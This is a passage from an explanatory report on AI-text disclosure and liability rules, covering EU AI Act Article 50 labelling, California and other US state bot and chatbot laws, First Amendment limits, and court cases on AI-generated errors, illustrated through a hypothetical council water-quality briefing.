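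The European Commission's code explains how signatories can meet the two conditions. Media companies that follow recognised editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories, such as a council, need a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and explains who reviews texts and how. They don't have to document the review of individual texts.

The code's wording could also mislead readers. It defines the texts it covers as those with no human review *and* nobody who holds editorial responsibility. Taken literally, this would exempt an unchecked AI paragraph that a council publishes under its own name. The Act exempts a text only if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so the council would still have to label the paragraph.

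### First exposure and the label itself

People must receive the information no later than their first exposure to the text. The Commission interprets this as applying to each reader separately, so a resident who finds the council's page six months after publication is as entitled to the notice as the first visitor. A single social media announcement that the council's water pages use AI wouldn't meet the duty.

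Section 2 of the code sets out how signatories should label text. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance. The code doesn't cover Article 50(1) (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*), so providers of agents have only the guidelines to help them design their notices.

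The main element of a label is the abbreviation "AI" in capital letters, which stays in English unless national language law prevents this. Signatories can design their own label or use one of three free EU icons, which read "AI generated", "AI modified" or "AI". In user tests in several EU countries, versions with an explanatory word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear than those without one.

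Neither of the longer icons quite fits the council's paragraph, because an AI system wrote it and a person then changed two sentences. "AI modified" could suggest that a person wrote the text and an AI system changed it. The code allows the plain icon with a line such as "Written by AI, edited by council staff", which would be more accurate.

A label on text can go above it, near the headline or in a note at the beginning, and readers must be able to notice it without clicking anything. Signatories may label only the part that AI wrote, which suits a long page with one AI paragraph and keeps the label close to the words people are likely to copy.

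If people are likely to miss a label at the beginning of a text, the European Commission expects further notices later on where possible. For example, a resident might follow a link to the middle of a long council report. The Commission's code also encourages signatories to work with publishers and platforms to preserve labels when others redistribute the text, but this is voluntary.

The code encourages providers to offer deployers tools for adding visible labels (Slaughter and May, *Transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026). If the summarising agent had put a short disclosure inside each summary, the colleague would probably have seen it in the employee's email.

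Signatories must also review well-supported reports of missing labels and correct any breach without undue delay. A resident who suspects that AI wrote the water page could report it to the council, but would need more evidence than an impression of its style.

### From the employee's email to the news site

Suppose again that the town is in the EU and the council is the deployer of the summarising agent. Article 50 doesn't require a label on the employee's email. The email is internal correspondence, so the council hasn't published anything, and a person sent it, so the colleague isn't interacting directly with an AI system. Article 50 still allows the employee to mention the AI summary, and one sentence would have been enough to warn the colleague.

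The paragraph needs a label when the colleague posts it on the council's website. Anyone can read it there, and the safety of a town's water is a matter of public interest. The council accepts responsibility for its website, but the employee only edited two sentences and the colleague only copied the text, so nobody has reviewed its substance. Article 50(4) makes no exception for a colleague who didn't know AI was involved.

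The council could avoid the label by having its chemist check the paragraph before publishing it. The chemist wouldn't need to know who wrote it, since the facts need checking either way. A council that checks everything it publishes about public health can therefore comply even when it has lost track of which texts came from AI.

The news site's translation probably needs a label too, although it needs no machine-readable mark. The Commission's examples of exempt text include a human-written article translated with AI and then reviewed by a person, which implies that the same translation without review would need a label. Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) includes translation among the routine uses of AI that may require disclosure, depending on how much editorial control people exercise.

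An editor at the news site could review the translation and publish it without a label. Comparing it with the council's page would show that the translation is faithful, but not that the figure for lead is right. Since fact-checking is part of the minimum, the editor should also confirm the figure with the council or look at the sampling results. The guidelines don't say how far the fact-checking requirement applies to a translation, and small news sites may well assume that a language check is enough.

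If the site instead copied the paragraph word for word without using AI, Article 50(4) would not require it to label the text, because the duty applies only to deployers. The Commission strongly encourages such sites to preserve existing labels, but there would be one to preserve only if the council had added it.

### The dispute over the editorial exception

Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that a publisher can run a wholly AI-written article without a label if a named person signs off on it, while an email that Claude merely proofread gets a watermark. The comparison is a little unfair, because readers can see a label but not a watermark. The guidelines also require fact-checking, so a signature isn't enough. But Stan is right that the labelling exception doesn't depend on how much of the article AI wrote.

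The exception is easier to defend as a rule about responsibility. The European Commission's code states that labels are meant to inform people about a text's origin, not its trustworthiness. A resident deciding whether to drink the water is better protected if a chemist has checked the lead figure than if the text is labelled "AI" and nobody has checked it. The exception also gives publishers a reason to check, since they can then leave out a label that might put readers off.

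FERPI, the Italian public relations federation, similarly argues that transparency doesn't replace communicators' own responsibility (Riva 2026, *AI Act, FERPI*). By the same principle, labelling a text doesn't replace checking it. A council that labels its water page but leaves the wrong figure in place has complied with Article 50(4) and still misinformed its residents.

How well this works depends on whether the reviews are real, which outsiders have few ways to check. Krisztina Rozgonyi, a researcher interviewed by Journalism Funders Forum, expects regular professional editing to qualify and suggests that small outlets may now need to write down their editorial policies. A written policy shows who is responsible. But because the code doesn't require signatories to document individual reviews, an authority that questions an article may have to rely on an editor's memory. An obvious error,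 such as an invented football match, would suggest that nobody checked the facts, but an article without one could also have been published unread.

The exception also makes a missing label hard to interpret. An unlabelled page might have been written by a person, or it might be AI text that somebody checked, or AI text that the publisher should have labelled. The news site's editor can't tell which of these the council's unlabelled paragraph is, and neither can a researcher who wants to measure how much public information AI writes. European newspapers could lawfully disclose AI text as rarely as the audited American ones did, provided their editors had reviewed the articles.

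Lawmakers could keep the exception and still preserve a record of the text's origin by requiring a short public note of AI involvement, for example in a page's edit history. Readers would see no label on checked text, but anyone tracing an error that the review had missed could find out that AI had drafted the text. The European Commission's code already lets signatories record the type of AI involvement, but doesn't require them to do so or to publish the record. Newspapers could reasonably object that a compulsory note would expose part of their editorial process. That objection is weaker for a council reporting on its own water, because it has no sources to protect.

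## US state laws on bots and AI disclosure

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 50, so the rules depend on the state. Most state disclosure laws cover either live conversations with an AI system or AI-generated images, video and audio. Almost none of them therefore cover written text once somebody passes it on, even in California, which has gone further than most states.

### California's bot law

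California passed its bot law, SB 1001, in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. *Business and Professions Code section 17940*, as published on Public.Law, defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". "Online" means on a public-facing website or app, such as a social network. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a simple script that repeats prewritten messages counts too.

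Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot with intent to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity. The offence is narrow because the user must also aim to deceive that person about the content of the message, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election.

Suppose the town in the water-quality example is in California, and a company that sells water filters runs an automated account that poses as a local parent. If the account doubles the true figure for lead to sell more filters, the company breaks the law. If it posts the true figure, the law probably doesn't apply, because the company has deceived readers only about who is speaking, not about the water. The law also wouldn't cover someone who used a bot to spread the false figure just to embarrass the council, unless they hoped to influence a vote.

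Users of bots are not liable under this law if they clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot. The filter company could therefore comply with the bot law by adding "I am a bot" to its false posts, but the posts would still violate the general law on false advertising.

California's bot law applies to public bodies as well as companies, according to a State Assembly analysis of a later bill, AB 410. That bill would have broadened the law, but it stalled in committee in August 2025 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). The bot law has no penalties of its own, so prosecutors would probably have to use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

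A person who forwards a bot's text has no duty under the bot law. Copying the filter company's post into an email to neighbours does not make a resident's account a bot. The company's disclosure only has to inform the people the bot itself communicates with, so the company remains protected even if the resident leaves out the notice.

The definition is harder to apply when an agent drafts every post and an employee clicks "publish". The company would have a good case that each post is the result of a person, because the definition covers an account's actions and posts and includes nothing about who chose the words. The invented journalists in the Iranian campaign would probably also have been outside the law, because people ran the operation.

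### The AI Transparency Act

The California AI Transparency Act is closer to the EU's marking duty. The legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942. In 2025, AB 853 broadened it and, as Sidley notes, delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU duty took effect. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote much of the Act with immediate effect. The table draws on *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), in which the law firm Morrison Foerster compares the Act before and after SB 1000.

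| | August and September 2026 | Since SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Those with more than a million monthly users | Those of any size, if the public in California can use the system |
| Visible label | Provider must offer users the option | No duty |
| Hidden disclosure | Required | Required, and must show whether AI created or altered the content |
| Free checking tool | Required | Required, but a provider can send users to another company's tool |

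The old version called the visible label a "manifest disclosure", a term unrelated to the manifests in Content Credentials. In the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the legislature expresses concern that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. The concern is reasonable, but a provider can now comply without offering any visible sign of AI origin.

The hidden disclosure must name the provider, the system and its version, state when the content was created or altered, and include a unique identifier. To the extent technically feasible, it must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and compatible with recognised industry standards. C2PA is a recognised standard, but its metadata can be removed, as TechInformed notes, so providers may also need a watermark to meet the permanence requirement.

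The checking tool must be open to the public, with reasonable limits to prevent misuse. Users can upload a file or give a web address, and the tool normally may not reveal personal information it finds in the content. This access is broader than under the EU's code of practice, which lets providers restrict some text detectors to verified experts.

But California's tool doesn't have to check text, because the Act's duties cover only images, video and audio, even though its definition of a generative AI system includes systems that write text. A draft from May 2024, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), still covered text, but legislators later removed the word from the Act's substantive provisions, according to LexBlog. California's rules differ greatly from the European ones on text, although the chairs of the working group for the marking part of the EU code described the European rules as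 aligned with California's, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*.

Suppose the council publishes the water paragraph with an AI-generated picture of the treatment works and a recording in an AI voice. The picture and the recording need hidden disclosures, but the paragraph doesn't. The disclosure in the recording would identify the voice system, not the agents that wrote the words. If the voice system is designed primarily as assistive technology, it is exempt until 2029, so a recording made for blind residents might have no disclosure either.

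Whether Californians get watermarked text depends on EU law and on how widely each company applies its watermark. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text everywhere, while OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's by default only in the EU.

### Licensees and platforms

The Act also covers businesses that license a provider's system. The first version required providers to bind licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add hidden disclosures. If a provider learned that a licensee had disabled this ability, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours (Morgan Lewis, 2026). SB 1000 replaced this with a longer procedure.

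Suppose a provider learns at nine o'clock on a Monday that a start-up licensing its image generator has switched off the disclosure. The provider has 72 hours, until nine on Thursday, to end the license or send the start-up a notice. After a notice, the start-up has 96 hours, until nine the following Monday at the latest, to restore the disclosure or stop using the system and to report which it did. If the start-up does neither or fails to report, the provider must inform the state's attorney general.

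These deadlines don't begin until the provider knows about the change, and the Act doesn't require the provider to look for changes. The duties also apply only to those who run the system, so an employee who loses an AI picture's metadata by taking a screenshot doesn't violate the Act.

From 1 January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). That account was written before SB 1000.

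Large platforms have new duties from the same date. The Act covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services, and search engines, if they have more than two million monthly users. AB 2713, signed on the same day as SB 1000, revised those duties. Its final text, also published by CalMatters (2026), requires platforms to detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies the content as AI-generated, and let them inspect it. To the extent technically feasible, platforms must not knowingly strip the data from content that people upload or download. If The Washington Post repeated its test next year, any large platform that knowingly removed a video's credentials could face a penalty.

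The platform duties may cover some text, because AB 2713 refers to "content" without limiting the format. If somebody uploads the signed PDF of the water briefing to a large file-sharing service, the service should keep the file's Content Credentials and make them available. The duties are less clear for the hidden characters that C2PA uses for plain text. A social network that deliberately deletes long runs of invisible characters might be stripping provenance data, but AB 2713 covers only data that fits widely adopted specifications, and the network could argue that hardly anyone uses this method. Platforms can probably ignore proprietary text watermarks for the same reason.

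*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark" among the September laws. If that refers to AB 2713, the description is too broad, because the bill restricts only large platforms. The council's employee remains free to delete any marks in a text.

The Act's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for a provider or platform. Thirty days of violations would cost $150,000 and a full year about $1.8 million, well below the EU's maximum fines for large companies. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. SB 1000 ended any earlier lawsuit over conduct that the revised Act allows.

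### Laws that apply during a conversation

Other states mostly regulate situations where a person might mistake an AI system for a human. Maine's Chatbot Disclosure Act has applied since September 2025. It requires businesses to tell consumers they are dealing with an AI chatbot if a reasonable consumer couldn't tell it from a human, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025).

Utah's 2024 AI law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks. People in regulated occupations, such as nurses, must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, for instance when the AI collects health information and gives medical advice. Another Utah law from 2025 requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

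New York and California have special rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Since November 2025, operators in New York have had to remind users at set intervals that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, dated October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025), generally requires the disclosure only if a reasonable person would be misled.

California added to these rules in September 2026 with SB 1119, which strengthens protections for children who use companion chatbots. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) calls it the only US law that requires operators to submit to independent child safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can sue for the child. This session's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to public authorities, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next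 Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

One of those bills, AB 1609, covers customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A business may not present its chatbot as human. If customers could be misled, it must tell them that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human", in the words of a California State Senate analysis. It must also make a good-faith effort to connect customers who ask for a human agent with one within 15 minutes, or schedule an appointment. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Newsom signed the bill on 28 September, so under California's usual timetable it cannot take effect before January 2027.

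The table compares the main laws. "After forwarding" means after a person copies the AI system's words and sends them to somebody else.

| Law | Trigger | Who must act | Covers text? | Duty after forwarding | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Deception to make a sale or influence a vote | User of the bot | Yes | None | Probably public prosecutors, under general law |
| AI Transparency Act, providers | AI creates or alters an image, video or audio | Provider | No | None for the sender | Attorney general, city and county lawyers |
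| AI Transparency Act, platforms (from 2027) | Standard provenance data in uploaded content | Large platform | Possibly, in signed files | Platform must keep and show the data | Same |
| AB 1609 | Customer could mistake the chatbot for a person | Very large business | Yes | None | Public prosecutors |
| California companion chatbots | User could mistake the chatbot for a person | Operator | Yes | None | Includes private suits over harm to children |
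| New York companion chatbots | Start of a conversation, then set intervals | Operator | Yes | None | Attorney general |
| Maine | Consumer could mistake the chatbot for a person | Business | Yes | None | Attorney general, with limited private suits |
| Utah, general rule | Consumer asks | Business | Yes | None | Consumer protection agency |

These laws serve the person in the conversation fairly well. But if a Maine resident gets advice from a shop's chatbot and posts it on a neighbourhood forum, the neighbours have no right to know that a chatbot wrote it.

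Two California laws require disclosure on the document itself. AB 3030, from 2024, requires hospitals and clinics to put a notice at the top of letters and emails about a patient's health if generative AI wrote them. The notice isn't required if a licensed health professional reads and reviews the message, much as human review can remove the EU's labelling duty.

California's SB 524, from 2025, covers police reports written wholly or partly with AI. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed it. The police agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI. A defence lawyer who receives the report third-hand can therefore see the notice and try to obtain the draft. Of California's laws, SB 524 comes closest to requiring a provenance record for text. But it might not have exposed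 the invented football match in the West Midlands, because an officer who copies one false claim from an AI search may not think of the report as AI-written.

### The water briefing in California

If the whole water-quality chain took place in California, none of these laws would require a mark or label on the paragraph. The two agents exchange the briefing out of public view, and nobody is trying to sell anything or influence a vote. The employee knows the summariser is an AI system. People then send the email and post the paragraph on the website, and the news site's translation is text. In the EU, the council would have to label the published paragraph unless someone had properly reviewed its substance.

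Changing the story slightly would bring in some of the laws.

| What happens | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The council adds an AI-generated picture | AI Transparency Act | The image system's provider must include a hidden disclosure |
| Somebody uploads the signed PDF to a large platform in 2027 | AI Transparency Act | The platform should keep and show the credentials |
| A bot posing as a parent exaggerates the lead figure before a vote on a water bond | Bot law | Whoever uses the bot is liable unless they disclose it |
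| A very large private company answers residents' questions about their water service through a chatbot | AB 1609 | The company must give notice if residents could be misled |
| An agent tries to comment at a council meeting on its own behalf | SB 1159 | The agent does not count as a person |

The fourth row may have little effect, because AB 1609 exempts businesses that comply with certain public utilities laws, and a regulated water company could be one of them. AB 1609 does not cover the council's chatbot, because the council is not a private business.

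California's SB 1159 protects public bodies from AI-generated text rather than informing the public about it. Governor Newsom approved it on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). A State Assembly analysis describes fears that AI-generated comments and records requests could overwhelm agencies and misrepresent what residents think. Many local governments supported the bill. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed it, arguing that it would make public participation harder without doing much to prevent fraud.

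The Assembly analysis proposed an amendment to protect people who use AI to help them take part. This would matter to a resident who had Claude translate a complaint from Polish, since a detector can't distinguish that kind of help from other uses of AI.

### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A required "written by AI" notice makes a writer add words they would have left out, and may lead readers to dismiss the message without considering it.

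Political writers have an especially strong objection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for a woman whom Ohio had fined for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A Californian who uses an agent to write anonymously about the water bond could rely on that case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to a broader draft of the bot law because someone wrongly accused of running a bot might have to give up their anonymity to prove they were human.

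States can reply that the Court allows some compulsory disclosures in commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no fee" terms to disclose that clients might still owe costs. Under that decision, a state can require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. "You are talking to an AI system" is short and factual, so Maine's law and AB 1609 seem fairly likely to survive a challenge.

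*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) offers some support for bot disclosure rules outside ordinary advertising. The Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past donations had reached charities, but it added that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A notice that an account is a bot is similar because it describes the speaker without changing the message.

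A longer or more intrusive notice is harder to defend. In 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election media, partly because the required label would have filled the screen in a parody video. A general duty to label political writing would probably meet even more resistance if it covered people who used AI only to polish their own opinions.

The bot law avoids much of this difficulty by requiring an intent to deceive, since the First Amendment gives fraud little protection. Its narrow scope makes it more likely to survive in court, but also means it doesn't cover the water-quality chain. Lawmakers who wanted to cover that chain could start with official information from public bodies, because a state has much more freedom to require disclosure from its own agencies and councils than from private writers.

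### Attempts to override state law

Congress could replace these laws with a national rule or block them. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again looking for a way to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The following month, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and federal agencies to look for ways to override them.

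In June 2026, a bipartisan draft AI framework in the House of Representatives proposed overriding state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names the sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It also reports a safety group's criticism that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

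The effect on disclosure laws would depend on the bill's wording. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the override as covering state laws related to AI development. The bot law and the chatbot notices would have a good chance of surviving, because they regulate how people and businesses use AI. California's AI Transparency Act would be more likely to be overridden, because it requires providers to build hidden disclosures into their systems.

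States have kept legislating. WilmerHale reports that while Newsom was deciding on California's bills at the end of September, AI company executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a plan that favours self-regulation.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws. It is right that an executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, but a federal regulation can override one if Congress has given the agency that power. A court would have to decide whether any existing federal statute gives an agency such power over AI disclosure.

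## Who answers when the label goes missing

Readers may never learn that AI wrote a text, even when nobody has broken the law. Disclosure rules apply only to particular roles, and many of the people and companies that handle a text are in none of them. Liability for what the text says, by contrast, usually falls on whoever issued it under their own name.

### What each role can do

The table shows the position under Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

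| Role | What it can know | What it can control | What Article 50 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Requests to the model and the accounts behind them | The watermark | Nothing directly |
| System provider | What its system writes, but rarely where the text goes | Marks, notices and terms of use | Marks on output, and notices to people who deal with the system |
| Organisation using the agent | Which agents it uses and what it publishes | Review, labels and contracts | Labels on some published text |
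| Its employee | Which tool supplied the text | What to tell the next person | Nothing personally |
| Operator of an intermediary agent | What its agent received and sent | Whether the source's name stays with the text | Only its duties as a provider or deployer |
| Platform | Marks in uploaded files | Whether to keep and show them | Nothing, if it only distributes content |
| Private person who reposts | Often only who sent the text | Whether to copy the label | Nothing |

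Model makers are best placed to watermark text, but the marking duty falls on system providers, so the European Commission only encourages model makers to add marks. As Slaughter and May point out, the first draft of the code of practice would have imposed firm obligations on model makers that signed it. The final version leaves marking at the model level voluntary.

A customer can become a provider. If the council trains the summarising agent on its old reports and puts it into service as "TownBrief", it becomes the provider of a new system and has to make sure TownBrief marks its output. The original company remains responsible for its own version. The council doesn't become a provider by using the agent as supplied, even if it builds the agent into its existing office software.

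The deployer is whoever decides to use a system, and for what purpose and how. Employees who follow their employer's instructions are not separate deployers, so an authority would pursue the council over the missing label on its water page, not the employee who posted the text. The council also keeps its duty if it hires a freelancer to run the agent but retains control of the work.

A client that commissions work is not a deployer if it leaves the supplier to decide whether and how to use AI. If the council hired a consultancy to write the water page, and the consultancy chose to use the drafting agent, the consultancy would be the deployer. This gives clients a reason to leave the choice of tools to their suppliers. The council should still be able to ask whether a supplier used AI without taking on a duty, because asking is different from deciding that the supplier should use it.

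The company that hosts the summarising agent can see both the briefing its agent receives and the summary it sends on. The company's duties concern its own agent's output and, if it has signed the code, the metadata in files it receives. The drafting agent's operator has even fewer duties, because it published nothing and its agent only sent text to another machine. If that operator is outside the EU and could not have foreseen that the text would end up there, the AI Act probably doesn't apply to it.

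### Platforms and private people

Platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers, and Article 50 doesn't bind them. The European Commission says they are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks and labels. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections and public health. It lists labelling deceptive media as one possible measure, but that passage covers images, audio and video, not text.

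Labelling is incomplete even for images and video. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded the output of ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61 per cent of the uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin, and they commonly stripped those signals afterwards. In a separate sample of posts on sensitive topics, platforms had labelled only a third of the deepfakes that experts identified. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

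Platforms report removing synthetic media far more often than labelling it. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, examined about 153 million moderation decisions on synthetic media in the DSA's public database. About 130 million were removals and 1.4 million were labels. These figures cover only the decisions that platforms reported, so they don't show how often platforms label AI content overall. A platform may also have removed a synthetic video for a reason other than its being synthetic.

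Medium, a site for articles, uses software to check for AI writing and has people review any positive result, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The same study found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when they wrongly label their work as AI-made.

People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties, even if they post the results on social media. The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity or acts for an employer. Someone who only reposts another person's AI text is not a deployer, and neither is a news site that copies it. Adding a label voluntarily doesn't make anyone a deployer, so people who repost AI text can mention its origin without taking on new duties under the Act.

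### A chain in which nobody breaks a rule

In the original water-quality example, the council breaks EU law because it publishes a paragraph about public health with neither a label nor a proper review. In a slightly different version, the council doesn't break the law. A resident emails the council about lead, and the employee replies with the edited paragraph. The resident posts it in a public neighbourhood group on a social network, and the news site quotes it word for word.

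| Step | Why nobody has to disclose the AI |
|---|---|
| The drafting agent sends its briefing to the summarising agent | No person sees the message |
| The summarising agent shows the employee 150 tokens in a chat window | The code requires no watermark on so short a text, and a trained employee knows the tool is AI |
| The employee reads, edits and emails the paragraph | A person sends it, and a private email is not a publication |
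| The resident posts it | The resident used no AI |
| The social network displays it | The network only distributes the post |
| The news site quotes it | The site used no AI |

Thousands of people could read the paragraph without learning that two AI systems had worked on it. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of Article 50 can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority would find no breach here.

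*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents could become so diffuse that it has little effect. The problem in this chain is simpler, in that the employee knew about the summarising agent but had no duty to tell the resident.

### Liability for what the text says

Labeling text as AI-written doesn't compensate people misled by a false statement in it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

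In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided a claim against the airline for a British Columbia tribunal that handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

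Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the ruling does not establish whether the chatbot used generative AI. In the legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) treats the decision as a small step from earlier law on automated tools. The principle doesn't depend on the technology, because a company would also be responsible for a careless mistake on a page its staff wrote.

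A resident who sued the council over a wrong lead figure might find it harder to win. Suppose the page exaggerated the lead level and the resident bought an expensive filter. Under the test Rivers applied, the resident would have to show that the council owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada's duty came from selling flights to Moffatt. A stranger who read the news site's translation would have a much weaker connection to the council. An "AI" label wouldn't prove that the council had been careful, though the council might argue that the label made relying on the page less reasonable.

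A supplier may also have to answer to its client. In July 2025, Deloitte Australia completed a report for the Australian government on the computer system that automates welfare penalties. According to CFO Dive, the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that did not exist. Emails released by DEWR, the government's employment department, show that a welfare academic raised concerns about the report with a journalist, who then contacted the department.

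Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce the report, according to a news story quoted by Willison (2025). It refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract of about A$440,000. The department thought the substance of the review still stood. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes" but didn't mention AI.

If the same thing happened in the EU today, Deloitte would probably be the deployer. The department would have no labelling duty unless it had helped decide how Deloitte used AI. But it would still have to explain to the public why it had relied on a report with invented sources.

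Courts have held lawyers responsible for what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, which cited several court decisions that did not exist. A federal judge in New York fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, partly because they had stood by the invented decisions after the court questioned them. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

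*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California case, is closer to the water-quality chain. A lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at another firm, who used its research in a brief without knowing it came from AI. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. The retired judge overseeing part of the case ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 but did not penalise any lawyer individually. He also criticised the first lawyer for passing on the material without disclosing its origin. The second firm still had to answer for the brief, because its lawyers could have checked the citations without knowing who or what had found them.

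None of these cases involved one agent passing work to another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes responsibility as spreading across owners, users and designers once agents trigger each other's actions, and considers this a central unresolved problem. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews proposals to adapt the law of agency, which can make a principal answer for what its agent does. One proposal would identify the principal by its involvement, supervisory power and ability to control the agent directly. By that test, the principal would probably be the drafting agent's operator rather than the council. If the council could find the operator, it might then recover some of its losses.

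*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests company law as a model, since it holds the firm liable as a single entity rather than its individual employees. This could work well for a group of agents that one company runs. But the water-quality agents come from different companies, so somebody would have to create a body that answers for both.

### Contract terms between links

Contracts can add duties that the law leaves out. If a deployer's content passes through a complex distribution chain, the European Commission expects the deployer to take proportionate steps, such as agreeing terms with its distribution partners, to keep any required label visible to readers. According to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content*, providers that sign the code must also prohibit users from intentionally stripping metadata. That prohibition doesn't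 help when an employee strips metadata unintentionally by copying and pasting text.

When the council buys the summarising agent, its contract could require the supplier to name any other AI system whose text the agent used, keep the original files for a year, and pass on corrections. The supplier would then need similar terms with the drafting agent's operator. EU data protection law already requires a company that processes personal data for another to impose the same obligations on its subcontractors. The cost would be reasonable for regular suppliers, but if the agent finds a briefing on the open web, its supplier has no contract with the briefing's author.

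*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes stronger terms, called "liability firebreaks", for long chains of agents. At certain points, an agent would have to accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. The summarising agent would then have to accept liability for the briefing it received or ask the employee, who might learn that the drafting agent existed. But few suppliers would want unlimited liability for another company's lead readings, so agents might stop often. Busy employees would soon approve the requests without reading them.

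Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, and the news site has no agreement with the council. The council could publish its page under a licence that requires anyone who reuses the text to keep the AI notice. But such licences usually depend on copyright, which may not cover text that an AI system wrote.

### Where the burden should sit

People disagree about who should be responsible. In interviews for *Signals of Provenance* (2025), a study of how sighted and blind people deal with AI indicators on media, some participants wanted platforms to be mainly responsible, some wanted creators to be, and others wanted both to share the responsibility. One participant would never leave the task to the community, because its members "don't know what they're looking at".

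Marking is easiest for the first provider. A few companies make the models behind most agents, and once they have built a watermark into their software, marking another text takes very little extra work and doesn't depend on anyone remembering to do it. WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) argues for extending this approach to open-weight models. Their makers would build in marks during training, developers who adapt the models would preserve the marks where feasible, and hosting sites would keep or add them. Without such a rule, people who use these models informally, including those who spread disinformation, have no obligation to mark text at any point.

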